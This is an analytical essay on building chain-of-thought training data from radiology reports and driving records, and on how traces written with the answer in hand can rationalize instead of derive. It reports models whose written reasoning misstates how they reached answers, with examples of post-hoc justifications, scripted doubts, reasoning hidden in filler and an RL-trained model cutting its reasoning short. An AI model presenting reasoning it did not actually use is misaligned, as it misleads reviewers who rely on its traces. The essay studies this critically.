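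Baranowski's unpublished study of clinical psychologists, which Ericsson and Simon also cite, is even more relevant because it tested experts. The psychologists judged patient profiles twice, and the second time some had to explain their judgments when the experimenter asked. These psychologists took two or three times as long and seemed to weigh the cues differently than before. Ericsson and Simon suggest that explaining turned a judgment based mostly on recognition into a more deliberate one.

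The CheXthought radiologists had to cover a set list of topics, so their recordings may likewise describe a more deliberate reading than they would do at work. A developer may still prefer to train on the more careful reading, as long as nobody mistakes it for routine practice.

### What radiologists see at a glance

Practice reduces what experts can report. Ericsson and Simon argue that a person recognizes a familiar pattern in perhaps a tenth of a second and keeps only the result in short-term memory. Steps that a beginner performs one at a time and could describe become automatic, and the expert can no longer describe them. Ericsson and Simon discuss chess grandmasters, but researchers have tested radiologists directly.

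In *Interpreting Chest Radiographs without Visual Search*, Kundel and Nodine (1975) showed ten radiologists ten normal and ten abnormal chest films for a fifth of a second each, which is too short to search an image. The radiologists still detected 70% of the abnormalities, compared with 97% when they had unlimited time. Kundel and Nodine concluded that a reading starts with an impression of the whole image, which then guides the eyes to places that need checking.

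In *The Gist of the Abnormal* (2013), Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, then asked them to rate how abnormal each one seemed and to mark the abnormality on a blank outline. The radiologists' ratings distinguished abnormal images from normal ones better than chance, but they did no better than chance at marking the location. With more time, a radiologist might find a small mass and record it as the reason for suspicion, although the suspicion came first. The mass could still be a sound reason for the final diagnosis. In Kundel and Nodine's study, radiologists missed three in ten abnormalities at a glance, so the search that follows contributes to the diagnosis, and a radiologist can describe at least some of that search.

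Eye-tracking shows that radiologists also fail to report things they have looked at. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978), in *Visual Scanning, Pattern Recognition and Decision-Making in Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, sorted missed lung nodules by how long the reader's gaze had rested on them. Readers had never looked at about 30% of them and had passed quickly over another 25%. They had looked at the remaining 45% long enough that the researchers classed the misses as decision errors. Gaze time doesn't show whether a reader consciously considered and dismissed such a nodule or never became aware of it. A think-aloud record might include the nodule in the first case but not in the second, while the report would omit it in both.

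Some of these omissions clearly occur because people weren't aware of what they left out. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into a CT scan of the lungs. Of 24 radiologists searching for nodules, 20 didn't notice the gorilla, though most of those 20 had looked straight at it. A cursor or gaze track therefore shows where a person looked but not what they noticed.

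### Which parts of a decision a record can contain

| Part of the decision | Speech during the task | Report written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence the person attended to | Much of it, with gaps when the task is hard | What they remember and choose to include |
| Options they considered and dropped | Often | Seldom, unless someone asks soon afterwards |
| How they recognized a pattern | No, only the result | No, only the result or a guess at the cause |
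| Influences they never noticed | No | Only by a lucky guess |

Leaving out a thought is a less serious problem than inventing one. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice to trust a think-aloud record for what it contains but not for what it omits. A later report needs more caution because the person may have filled the gaps with plausible reasons. Those reasons can still be correct, as they were when the readers explained their intelligence ratings, and they may support the conclusion better than the person's actual thoughts would.

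Better recording can't supply the information in the last two rows. Nisbett and Wilson learned about the effect of position by comparing people's choices, after asking people had failed to reveal it. A radiologist who says "that looks like pneumonia" is giving a conclusion based on years of looking at X-rays, without the steps that led to it from the image. A model that learns to write the same sentence has to learn from the images how to recognize pneumonia, and the text can't show whether it has.

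## How records are turned into chains of thought

Imitation training needs examples that go from a question through steps to an answer. Radiology reports and driving narrations don't have that form, so developers usually have a large language model write the missing steps. In most of the procedures below, the language model has the answer from the start, so it writes an answer-conditioned trace, a chain of thought written by a person or model that already had the answer.

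### Working back from the answer

For ChestX-Reasoner, Fan and colleagues base the question and answer on the report's impression and take the steps from its findings. They give GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the question, the answer and the report, and have it work in three stages:

1. GPT-4o writes a plan that lists what to check on the way to the answer.
2. It looks up each item in the report and enters the matching observation. If the report doesn't mention the item, GPT-4o enters "normal" or "no disease".
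3. It joins the entries into one continuous piece of reasoning.

One of the printed examples asks whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, and the stored answer is yes. The trace begins with a test of whether the heart's width divided by the chest's width is below 0.50. It contains no measurements, only a statement that the heart "appears mildly enlarged", followed by the inference that the ratio probably exceeds 0.50. GPT-4o inferred the ratio from the diagnosis, but the trace presents the ratio as the basis for the diagnosis. The trace also includes the phrase "upon examination of the image", although Fan and colleagues don't list the X-ray among GPT-4o's inputs.

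The conversion can also carry over a report's references to earlier scans. In another example, the question comes with only one image, but the trace describes a finding as chronic because it has not changed since "prior images".

Fan and colleagues justify the "normal" entries by assuming that physicians do not miss abnormal findings in their reports. But Jain and colleagues compared images with reports and found that radiologists do leave abnormalities out. GPT-4o has the whole report, so it would include an enlarged heart mentioned only under findings, but it would write "normal" for one that the report never mentions.

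### Three scores that compare texts

To grade traces, Fan and colleagues have GPT-4o extract the observations from each text. Let $M$ be the observations in a model's trace, $G$ those in the trace mined from the report, and $D$ those in the report itself. The three scores are

$$\text{factuality} = \frac{|M \cap D|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|G \cap M|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{effectiveness} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M|}.$$

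In the earlier example, three of the trace's four observations are in the report, so factuality is 3/4. If the mined trace has five observations and two of the four are among them, completeness is 2/5 and effectiveness is 2/4. The overall score is the average of the three, 0.55.

For factuality, an observation that isn't in the report still counts as correct if it means "normal" or "no disease", on the same assumption that radiologists rarely miss abnormalities. The entries that GPT-4o filled in for findings the report didn't mention therefore pass automatically.

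Before filtering, the mined traces had a factuality of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o's reasoning and 0.59 for Qwen2VL-72B's. Fan and colleagues present this as evidence of quality, but a high score is unsurprising because GPT-4o wrote the mined traces from the same reports used to check them. About 18% of the observations in an average trace still failed the check, even with the exception for normal findings. Fan and colleagues discarded every trace that scored below 1, which left 59,000 for training and about 1,000 for testing.

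All three scores compare one text with another. They don't use the X-ray or measure whether the answer follows from the steps. A trace like the one described earlier, which rules out four of five findings and then picks the option listing all five, could still get full marks for factuality. Completeness and effectiveness also use GPT-4o's choice of steps as the standard for good reasoning. The radiologists who graded the test traces had the X-rays, so their ratings are better evidence that the observations are true.

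The traces are also a small part of the training data. ChestX-Reasoner trains on 1.2 million questions with only an answer, about 20 times the number with a trace. The model is meant to answer questions about X-rays either directly or after reasoning, but it gets far more practice at answering directly.

### From a hundred dictations to a hundred thousand traces

*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes NV-Reason-CXR, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its developers began by having radiologists dictate their thoughts on 100 chest X-rays in English, Turkish or Vietnamese. Software transcribed the recordings, a language model corrected the medical terms and translated where necessary, and the radiologists edited the result. Each case produced 7 to 12 minutes of audio and one or two pages of text. The instructions encouraged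 radiologists to say when they were unsure and suggested an order, from image quality and medical devices through the lungs and heart to the bones. These are think-aloud records, though the suggested order is partly the developers' own.

A hundred cases were too few to train on, so Myronenko and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-120b, rewrite 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports in the style of the dictations. They gave it examples and instructed it to follow the same order, write in the first person and mention possible diagnoses along the way. They also instructed it to remove references to earlier scans, which avoids one of the faults in the ChestX-Reasoner traces, and to comment on which abnormalities were absent as well as which were present. A short report doesn't contain most of that information, and GPT-OSS-120b reads only text, so it couldn't check the X-ray.

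In NVIDIA's announcement of the model, a radiologist who worked on it says that AI now describes "what is going on in radiologists' heads". According to the announcement, the first stage of training used about 100,000 examples, a mix of the dictations and the rewritten reports, which would make the dictations about one example in a thousand. The paper describes the traces used in that stage as entirely synthetic.

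### One report before and after rewriting

Myronenko and colleagues show a radiology report alongside its rewritten version. The doctors wanted to check a chest tube. The radiologist found a small right pneumothorax (air that has escaped around the lung), a tube at the base of the right lung, and a little fluid around that lung, with a shadow that could be deflated tissue. The heart was enlarged and the left side was clear. The rewritten version expands this to 29 sentences.

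| Step in the rewritten text | In the report | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Front view | Quality acceptable, lungs well visible, nothing obstructing them |
| Devices | Tube at the base of the right lung | An earlier procedure to treat that lung |
| Airways | Nothing | Windpipe and both main branches open |
| Right lung | Small pneumothorax, a little fluid, a shadow that could be deflated tissue | Upper lobe fairly normal; pneumothorax is in the lower lobe and can be serious; it or an infection may have caused the fluid |
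| Left lung | Clear | Not much affected by the illness on the right |
| Lining of the lungs | Fluid on the right; none on the left, since that side is clear | Nothing |
| Heart | Enlarged | Possible heart disease |
| Lung roots | Nothing | Normal, with no swollen lymph nodes or masses |
| Upper abdomen | Nothing | Only partly visible, no free air under the diaphragm |
| Bones | Nothing | Collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs normal |
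| Summary | Pneumothorax, fluid with the shadow, enlarged heart | A need for close monitoring and perhaps further treatment |

Seven of the 29 sentences only announce the next step. Eight restate something from the report, sometimes with an extra detail, and 14 are new. Five of the new sentences are comments or guesses about causes and consequences, including the call for monitoring, although the prompt had ruled out recommendations. The other nine describe the X-ray. Most of those nine may well be true, because radiologists often leave out normal structures, but GPT-OSS-120b had no way to check them. The claim that the pneumothorax is in the lower lobe is more doubtful, because the radiologist didn't give a position and escaped air usually rises to the top of the chest when a patient is upright.

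The additions then carried over into other training texts. Myronenko and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120b turn the traces into structured reports, so that the model could learn to write those too. Their printed example, apparently for the same patient, lists the airways, lung roots and bones as normal. It adds that the central chest and soft tissues are normal, which neither earlier text mentions. It also marks the indication as "Not provided", although the original report had one.

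The trace mentions the chest tube before the pneumothorax because the template puts devices before lungs. Doctors often insert chest tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so a model could learn to infer a pneumothorax from the tube without seeing any escaped air. Myronenko and colleagues describe a case in which this probably happened. The trained model wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest tube.

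### Why the developers accepted the noise

Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that longer text can introduce noise, such as mild speculation. They assume that a large and varied set of traces will still teach the model robust patterns of reasoning.

In one of their experiments, a version trained on 25,000 rewritten reports scored 42.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed findings and false alarms, and a version trained on all 100,000 scored 49.7. After reinforcement learning on 227,000 labeled X-rays, the scores rose to 59.7 and 60.0, so the advantage of training on more reports almost disappeared. Both sets of rewritten reports contained the same kind of noise, so the comparison can't show whether the noise did any harm.

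The reinforcement learning reward depended mainly on the final list of abnormalities. Myronenko and colleagues found that without a further constraint, the model soon cut its reasoning short once the list was right, and left out the normal airways and bones. They wanted the model to write out its full search, so they penalized outputs shorter than 400 tokens. The model evidently didn't need the skipped steps to get the list right, though it may have needed others.

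### Doubts written to order

*Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DiagCoT, which gives the language model that writes the chains of thought both the X-ray and the radiologist's report. The model is prompted to consult the report and "generate an appropriate thought process", then to draft its own report and verify it.

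If the draft is wrong, Luo and colleagues prompt the model again, saying that a person has reviewed the conclusion and found it false, and that the model's own verification must agree. They also tell it how to continue, for example by backtracking or trying a new approach. They discard the case after three failed attempts. Once a draft is correct, they use a final prompt to have the model rewrite its steps in a more natural voice, with words such as "hmm" and "wait". A larger model then compares each rewritten trace with the radiologist's report and keeps only those that agree.

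The prompt required the model writing these traces to express doubt, and the model had the radiologist's report to correct itself from. A reader who finds "wait" followed by a correction would reasonably, but wrongly, take it for a change of mind. The model trained on these traces receives only the X-ray, but in one printed output it ends its reasoning with "This matches up with what I've seen in other reports". It may have learned this from traces whose writer did have a report to match.

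### From a recorded drive to a trace

Developers of driving models can build chains of thought from a person's account of the drive or from the path the car took. *Strategic Fusion of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with human notes on each maneuver and the reason for it, similar to the entries in BDD-X. These notes are abstract and don't give the order of events, so software combines them with data on the car's motion and with objects it detects in the video. The output is a longer, ordered description that includes a recommended maneuver. This recommendation restates the recorded action, because the software bases it on the notes about what the driver did.

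In *AutoVLA*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) present a vision-language-action model for driving whose reasoning traces don't need human-written explanations. They had a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describe the scene, pick out the important objects, predict what other road users would do and choose an action. They gave it the camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation instruction such as "Turn Left". They also gave it the true action from the recording as a hint, so it had the right answer before it described the scene.

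Zhou and colleagues did this because earlier reasoning data contained errors, such as a car repeatedly stopping at the same stop sign. They report that with the hint, the model produced far less nonsense and needed less correction. The navigation instruction also shows where the driver was meant to go, which the BDD-X viewers didn't know. But the model still has to guess why the driver slowed down or waited, and the hint only ensures that the guess fits what happened.

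The pipeline produced about 45,600 traces for one collection of drives and 7,200 for another. Zhou and colleagues also reformatted existing questions and answers about driving scenes into traces. People checked 3,000 of the generated traces and failed any with an error in the important objects, the causal reasoning or the action. They passed 88.8%, and the developers corrected or discarded the rest. If the unchecked traces failed at the same rate, about 5,600 of them would contain an error. The checkers could judge whether a cause was plausible, but not whether it was the driver's actual reason, which the recordings don't contain.

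In the training examples, the recorded path comes after the trace as a series of tokens, each standing for half a second of movement. The text and the path agree because both come from the same recording. As with ChestX-Reasoner, many examples have no reasoning, so the model can also learn to plan a path directly.

*AutoDrive-R²* (2025) uses a similar method. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote reasoning for about 8,000 pairs of images and recorded paths, and a second model reviewed and scored it. The final set has 6,000 examples. The recorded path was probably part of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's input.

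The alternative is to withhold the recorded path from the annotating model. *DeepSight* (2026) lists the model's inputs as the current camera image, earlier video, a driving command and an instruction. The developers attach the recorded path to each scene, and add a summary of the model's reasoning only if the model labels the scene complex. Because the model doesn't see the path, its reasoning is a real attempt to decide what to do, but it may disagree with what the driver did. If the reasoning supports slowing down where the driver kept going, the training example pairs it with a path that contradicts it. The developers filtered out two kinds of error, but both filters check whether a scene has reasoning when it should, not whether the reasoning matches the path.

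Hiding the action from the writer also doesn't help if the writer can see what happened next. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) notes that some driving traces cite causes from later in the video, which the trained model can't observe when it has to act. NVIDIA's Chain of Causation labels exclude such causes.

### What each writer knew

| Traces | Who or what wrote them | What the writer had | Did the writer know the answer? |
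|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-Reasoner | GPT-4o | Question, answer and radiologist's report | Yes |
| NV-Reason-CXR, dictated | Radiologists | The X-ray | Apparently not |
| NV-Reason-CXR, rewritten | GPT-OSS-120b | Radiologist's report and sample dictations | Yes |
| DiagCoT | A vision-language model trained on X-ray reports | The X-ray and the radiologist's report | Yes |
| *Strategic Fusion of Vision Language Models* | Automatic pipeline | Human notes on the maneuver and its reason, the car's motion, detected objects | Yes |
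| AutoVLA | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Camera images, the car's motion, navigation instruction, true action | Yes |
| *AutoDrive-R²* | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Camera images, paired with recorded paths | Probably |
| *DeepSight* | Qwen3-VL-235B | Camera images, earlier video, driving command, instruction | Apparently not |

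## What imitating an answer-conditioned trace can and cannot teach

Most of the developers described above gave the answer to the person or system that wrote the trace. The model trained on the trace gets only the X-ray or the camera images, and has to produce both the trace and the answer. It might learn to use the trace to reach the answer, but a little algebra shows that the training objective doesn't require this.

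### Two models with the same loss

Let $X$ be the input, such as an X-ray and a question about it, $R$ the trace and $A$ the answer. Because the trace comes before the answer, the loss in imitation training splits into two terms:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(R, A \mid X) = -\log \pi_\theta(R \mid X) - \log \pi_\theta(A \mid X, R).$$

The first term is small when the model predicts the trace well from the input, and the second is small when it predicts the answer well from the input and the trace. The average loss is lowest when the model reproduces the joint distribution of traces and answers in the training data, however it does so internally.

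Suppose the image determines the answer, as a clear X-ray shows whether the heart is enlarged. The trace $R$ then adds no information about the answer $A$ beyond what the image $X$ provides, so $I(A;R \mid X) = 0$. Now imagine two models that write identical traces. One works out the answer from the image and ignores the trace. The other infers the answer from the trace, because in the training data "yes" always follows a statement that the heart is too wide. Both assign the right answer a probability of 1 on every training example, so they have the same loss. The mechanism is therefore not identifiable from the data, even with more examples of the same kind.

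The two models would give different answers if an X-ray of an enlarged heart came with a trace that calls the heart normal. The training data contain no such pair, so training doesn't determine what a model does with one. An experimenter can create the pair by editing the trace, so intervention tests can distinguish the two models even though the loss can't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also argues, without the algebra, that a model can learn to produce the reasoning that leads to an answer and still reach the answer in another way.

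Even a model whose answer depends on its trace may not be reasoning in the way the text suggests. In the ChestX-Reasoner example about heart size, the trace describes the heart as mildly enlarged and then includes the inference that the ratio of heart to chest is too high. A model must already have made the diagnosis to predict the words "mildly enlarged" from the image. Its final "yes" may depend on the trace, but the inference about the ratio contributed nothing to the diagnosis.

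Real images often leave the diagnosis uncertain, and a trace written from a report can then contain information that the image lacks. For example, a radiologist who had last year's scan may have written "unchanged", which makes a harmless diagnosis more likely. Ignoring the trace raises the model's loss by $I(A;R \mid X)$ on average, so training teaches the model to use the trace. After training, though, the model writes the trace itself, without the earlier scan. It has to guess whether to write "unchanged", and its answer depends on that guess, so using the trace doesn't improve the diagnosis.

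### Why a trace can still help

Models often can't compute the answer directly, although the argument so far assumes they can. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of dividing $(x^2-1)(x+1)$ by $x^3-x$ and then subtracting $1/x$, where $x$ is $\pi$. The question fully determines the answer, which is exactly 1, so a trace adds no information. Yet when they asked GPT-4o and Claude for the answer alone, neither model got it right even once. Writing out the steps gives a model more computation and lets it work from intermediate results, such as $(x+1)/x$ for the division.

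When a model can't answer a question without a trace, ignoring the trace leads to a wrong answer and a higher loss, so training favors using it. The equal-loss argument therefore applies mainly to questions the model could answer without a trace. Many questions about X-rays are probably like this, and ChestX-Reasoner mostly trains on answering them directly. Even a model that needs the extra computation a trace provides may not need its words, since *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that leading models also make use of meaningless filler.

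The algebra shows only that a model could ignore its trace. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model trained on medical chains of thought does so. It cut off the model's reasoning on multiple-choice exam questions at successive points and measured the probability of each option. Before any reasoning was written, the option the model would eventually choose had an average probability of 0.75 before the training and 0.64 after it. During the reasoning, that probability dipped to 0.69 before the training and 0.49 after it. This is good evidence against the simplest account, in which training teaches a model to pick an option and then write reasoning to justify it. But the trained model still gave its eventual choice well over half the probability, on average, before the first step, and changes during the reasoning could reflect the extra computation as well as the content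 of the steps.

### The best case for answer-conditioned traces

Knowing the answer can be a legitimate help in finding good reasoning. Suppose that a model writes a trace and then an answer, and that developers have questions and correct answers but no traces. The model's chance of giving the correct answer is a sum over all the traces it might write:

$$P(A \mid X) = \sum_R P(R \mid X)\,P(A \mid R, X).$$

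*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) trains a model to increase this quantity. Bayes' rule says how likely each trace is, given that the answer turned out to be correct:

$$P(R \mid X, A) \propto P(R \mid X)\,P(A \mid R, X).$$

A trace gets a high weight if the model is likely to write it unaided and likely to answer correctly after writing it. For example, suppose a model can approach an X-ray of an enlarged heart in three ways.

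| Trace | Chance of writing it | Chance of then answering correctly | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the overall look of the image | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Compares heart and chest by eye | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Locates the edges and works out the ratio | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, the model's accuracy. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives the weights. If developers train the model on traces in these proportions, it will work out the ratio three times as often as before, and its accuracy will rise to 54% even if its chance of success with each kind of trace stays the same. A second round will raise accuracy to about 69%.

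This procedure is called expectation-maximization. The expectation step finds the weights, and the maximization step trains on traces in those proportions. It works because, for any weights $q(R)$ that add up to 1,

$$\log P(A \mid X) \ge \sum_R q(R) \log \frac{P(R, A \mid X)}{q(R)},$$

and the two sides are equal when the weights come from Bayes' rule. If training then raises the right-hand side, the left-hand side must rise at least as far. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on reasoning in the same terms.

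Developers can't list every trace a model might write, so they have to sample traces with the right weights. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that rejection sampling is a standard way to do this. The model attempts the question many times without seeing the answer, and the developers keep the attempts that reach the correct answer. In 1,000 attempts at the heart question, they would keep about 60 descriptions, 150 comparisons and 90 calculations, which matches the weights in the table.

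The method can only reward a useful trace if the model already uses it. Suppose the model ignores its trace and is right 30% of the time whatever it writes. Multiplying the traces' original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by 0.3 gives products of 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as before training. Developers then can't tell which traces were good from which attempts succeeded.

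### STaR

Rejection sampling breaks down on hard questions, because a model that never succeeds leaves nothing to keep. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, tried to solve this by giving the model a hint. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats a short loop:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes a trace and an answer for every training question.
2. The developers keep the traces that end in the correct answer.
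3. For each question that the model got wrong, they show it the correct answer and ask for a trace that leads there.
4. They delete the hint, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided, and train the original model on both sets of traces.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step "rationalization". They tested the loop on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is small by today's standards. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. On grade-school math problems the hints made little difference (10.1% without and 10.7% with), perhaps because they added traces for only 0.5% of the training questions.

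These results show that training on answer-conditioned traces can help a weak model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tried a similar procedure on a much stronger model, Qwen3-8B. Adding hinted traces for the problems it had failed to solve lowered its score on competition math from 95.2% to 91.2%. Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly all the problems, so it had less to gain than GPT-J from seeing more of them and more to lose from learning bad habits.

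Lee and colleagues argue that the harm arises because a model given the answer can justify it without searching for it, while a student trained on the resulting text must later work without the answer. This explanation is plausible and consistent with Bayes' rule. Rejection sampling also selects traces using the answer, because developers keep only those that reach it, but the model writes each trace without having the answer. A model that is given the answer and asked to explain it doesn't weigh traces by how likely they were to succeed. It may write something that it would never have written unaided, or that would never have led it to the answer.

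Some of STaR's traces have this fault. For a question about what a singer had after catching a foot on a wire, the trace begins "The answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble" and ends with the answer "stumble". Another trace goes from the premise that squirrels are not small dogs to the conclusion that a dog is barking up a tree. Both traces passed the filter because their answers are correct.

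In a third example, a model's answer contradicted its own reasoning. In some experiments, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data, and the model seems to have learned that the hint was always right. When asked where a man might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then answered "train station", the hinted option.

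Zelikman and colleagues warn that the method is less suited to tasks where guessing often succeeds. On a yes-or-no question, a worthless trace followed by a random guess passes the filter half the time. Many of the X-ray questions in the training sets described earlier are yes-or-no questions.

### Why reports are not samples of the right kind

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer thought process and try to recover that process. They had GPT-4o-mini insert the missing background and reasoning into pages about mathematics, then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the result. It scored 25.4% on a test of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the raw pages. Training on a step-by-step paraphrase of the pages gave 19.4%, so restating the text more clearly accounts for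 much of the improvement.

In another version, the small model wrote the missing thoughts itself. It sampled several candidates for each passage, using a method whose weights approach the correct ones as the number of samples grows. The model improved over at least three rounds. This is the closest precedent for turning reports into traces, and it shows that invented thoughts can be useful training material. Ruan and colleagues had no record of what the writers of the pages were thinking, so the result doesn't show that the invented thoughts resemble the real ones.

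Radiology reports and driving narrations differ from correctly weighted samples. Writers leave out their search, the possibilities they dropped and any cues they weren't aware of. They also include facts the model can't get from its input, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. Most importantly, how often each kind of trace appears depends on the conventions of report-writing, when it should depend on how likely the trace is to lead to the right answer.

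Suppose that in the heart example, 80% of the stored reports describe the overall look of the image, 15% compare heart and chest by eye, and 5% give the ratio, because busy radiologists write briefly. If a model learns to imitate those proportions, and each kind of trace leads to the right answer as often as before, the model will be right 20% of the time, down from 30% before training. In practice its accuracy may well rise, because imitation also trains it on the answers, but the improvement wouldn't come from better reasoning.

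### The search that solutions leave out

Xiang and colleagues make a related argument about mathematics. They hold that a textbook solution to an easy problem follows roughly the steps that someone would take to solve it, but that a solution to a hard problem does not. They write the real process as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a),$$

where $q$ is the question, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the printed steps, $a$ is the answer and the $z$'s are the thoughts that nobody wrote down. The solver finds the printed steps and the answer together, at the end.

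One example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point in a set until it touches another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. Contestants had to show that some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and uses no advanced mathematics. It begins by choosing a line with about half the points on each side, and the reason for this choice becomes clear only later. Few contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, and those who succeeded found the solution by drawing examples and experimenting. The solution is easy to find online, but there is little discussion of why the standard tools fail.

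A model that learns to write such solutions has to produce the right opening line without the experiments that suggested it. Xiang and colleagues argue that this can be as hard as answering a difficult question without any steps. They propose training models on the search as well, including its failed attempts, and call this record a "Meta Chain-of-Thought" (Meta-CoT).

They cite results on a set of competition problems as evidence. OpenAI's o1 models, which they believe carry out such a search in their reasoning, outperformed other models by a margin that mostly grew with difficulty. The other models wrote solutions about as long as people's. These results fit the theory but don't test it, since o1 differed from the others in more than the length of its reasoning.

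A report that an X-ray shows a feeding tube may have no search behind it worth recording, like the textbook solution to an easy problem. The argument applies to harder readings, where the radiologist lists only the findings that turned out to matter.

### Measuring the influence of the answer

A developer who has to show the writer the answer will want to know how much the answer shaped the trace. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this influence anchoring and propose three measures of it.

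Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace:

$$S_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\min(n_R(w), n_A(w))}{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,n_A(w)}.$$

The sums run over content words that are in the answer but not in the question. $n_R(w)$ counts how often a word occurs in the trace, $n_A(w)$ counts how often it occurs in the answer, and $\text{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight. If the answer has two equally rare words of this kind and the trace uses only one of them, the score is 0.5.

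Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the trace is to predict, token by token, for a model that can see the answer:

$$S_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t} \big[ H(p(\cdot \mid X, R_{<t})) - H(p(\cdot \mid X, A, R_{<t})) \big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. If four words are equally likely without the answer and only two with it, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so that position contributes 1 bit. To save computation, Peng and colleagues average over five points in each trace.

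Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction, and measures how much the trace helps to predict the answer:

$$S_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid X, R) - \ell(A \mid X)}{-\ell(A \mid X)},$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the score is cut off at 0 and 1. If the answer costs 4 bits per token without the trace and 3 bits with it, the score is 0.25.

The weakness of this last measure, which Peng and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that a valid derivation also makes the answer easier to predict. In the television problem, anyone who reads that 0.24 times 0.3 is 0.072 can predict "7.2%", so perfect reasoning would score close to 1, while a vague, unhelpful trace would score close to 0. The problem is milder in their own experiments, where the answers are long replies to open-ended questions and sound reasoning could lead to many different wordings.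 On a yes-or-no question about an X-ray, the measure couldn't distinguish a derivation from a rationalization.

### Telling a model to hide the answer

One possible remedy is to tell the writer not to reveal the answer in the trace. Peng and colleagues tested this on questions people had asked chatbots on the website LMArena. A small Qwen model received each question with a finished answer and wrote a trace to connect them. One prompt asked only for an explanation. Another told the model three times not to hint at the solution. A stronger version added that the model would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" if it leaked anything.

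On the table's scale, 0 is the average for traces written without the answer, and 50 is roughly the middle of the four methods. The last row is Peng and colleagues' own method, in which the model plans the trace before writing it.

| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't hint at the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
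| Don't hint, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of shared words but increased the answer's influence on the choice of each token. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of it. They suggest that a model told to avoid the answer has to keep checking for it. They haven't yet looked inside the model for signs of this checking.

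The increase is less certain than the explanation implies. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.4 with the threat. An earlier version of the paper reported the same effect using a measure of how uncertainty varies along the trace. When Peng and colleagues reran it with a better baseline, the effect mostly disappeared, and they dropped the measure because it depended too much on length and formatting. The safer conclusion is that hiding the answer doesn't remove its influence. Wording may matter, though. When Lee and colleagues told a model to derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end, students recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy they otherwise lost.

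### Writing an outline first

In Peng and colleagues' method, the writer first produces an outline, or skeleton. Each line has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description of the step that leaves out its result ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). The writer then expands the outline into a full trace. Another version trains a large model to write such outlines and traces reliably, then trains smaller models on its output.

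The outline is meant to limit how much of the answer gets through, but the limit isn't strict. With eight possible tags, each line can carry 3 bits, so ten lines can carry 30, enough to pick out one answer in a billion. A yes-or-no answer needs only one bit. The model can still see the answer when it expands the outline, and Peng and colleagues say they have no bound on what leaks at that stage. When they swapped in a different answer and had the model write again, a score for how much the wording changed was 0.812 with the plain prompt and 0.799 with the outline. The traces evidently still depended heavily on which answer the model saw, although some of the change would have occurred in any rewrite.

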